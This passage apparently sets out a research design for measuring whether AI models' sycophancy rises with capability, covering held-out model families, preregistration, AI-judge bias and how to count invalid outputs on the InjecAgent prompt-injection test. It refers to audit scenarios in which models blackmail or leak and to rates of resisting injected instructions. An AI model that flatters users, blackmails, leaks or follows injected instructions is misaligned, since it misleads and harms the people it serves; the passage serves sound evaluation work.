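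The capability score should come from a few benchmarks that the researcher runs on every model, none of them about truthfulness or flattery. The capability and sycophancy tests should use the same settings, such as the system prompt, answer length limit and extended thinking, and each model should use its developer's recommended chat template. Testing two or three wordings of the user's suggestion is worth the extra runs. In the audit, the blackmail and leaking scenarios gave only moderately consistent results about which models were safe, so a result from one scenario may not carry over to another.

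A study needs to decide in advance how to count unusable answers, because weak models produce more of them. On InjecAgent, a test of prompt injection, Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid output in only 116 of 300 cases, and it resisted the attack in 32% of those. Counting every invalid output as a successful attack lowers the resistance rate to 12%, and counting them all as safe raises it to 74%. Wang and colleagues reported all three versions, which is good practice.

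A program can mark short factual answers against a key, but some behaviours need an AI judge, which may be biased. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. The remedy is to score the answers again with a judge from another company. Desai and colleagues did this for four of their benchmarks, and their main results barely changed.

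Before running the sycophancy test, the researcher picks four of the 16 developers at random and sets their 12 models aside. The other 36 models are for fitting the curve. The researcher first predicts the rates of all 12 held-out models from capability alone, as if their developers were new. In a second test, the researcher uses the result for each held-out developer's smallest model to set that family's starting level, then predicts the two larger ones. The first predictions should beat guessing the average rate of the 36 fitted models, and the second should beat guessing that the larger models have the same rate as the smallest model in their family.

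The prediction, exclusion rules and code should go into a public registry that records the date. The prediction might state that sycophancy rises with capability within families, that the 95% interval for the slope will exclude zero, and that the curve's error on new developers' models will be at least a fifth smaller than the simple guess's error. It should also state what would count as failure. Before adding their last group of models, Wang and colleagues predicted a misalignment correlation between −0.20 and 0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The correlation fell in that range, but the interval included −0.44. Their notes had no independent timestamp, so outsiders can't verify when they made the prediction. They describe all their analyses as exploratory.

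After the held-out test, the researcher refits the data from all 48 models, using a mixed-effects regression with family averages to separate the within-family slope from the between-family slope. The main plot shows sycophancy against capability, with a line joining the three models in each family and the pooled line drawn over them. A second plot shows each family's own slope, and a third compares predicted and actual sycophancy rates for the held-out models.

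A study should report both slopes, with intervals from resampling developers and the range of each slope when one developer at a time is left out. It should also report estimates of ρ_x and ρ_u, and the average prediction error on held-out models next to that of the simple guesses. It should publish a table of every model's scores and number of unusable answers, so that other researchers can add newer model families.

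If the budget covers only 12 models, three sizes from each of four developers is still the best choice for this question. The researcher should then report the trend in each family and leave out the pooled correlation, because it would rest on the equivalent of about nine models.
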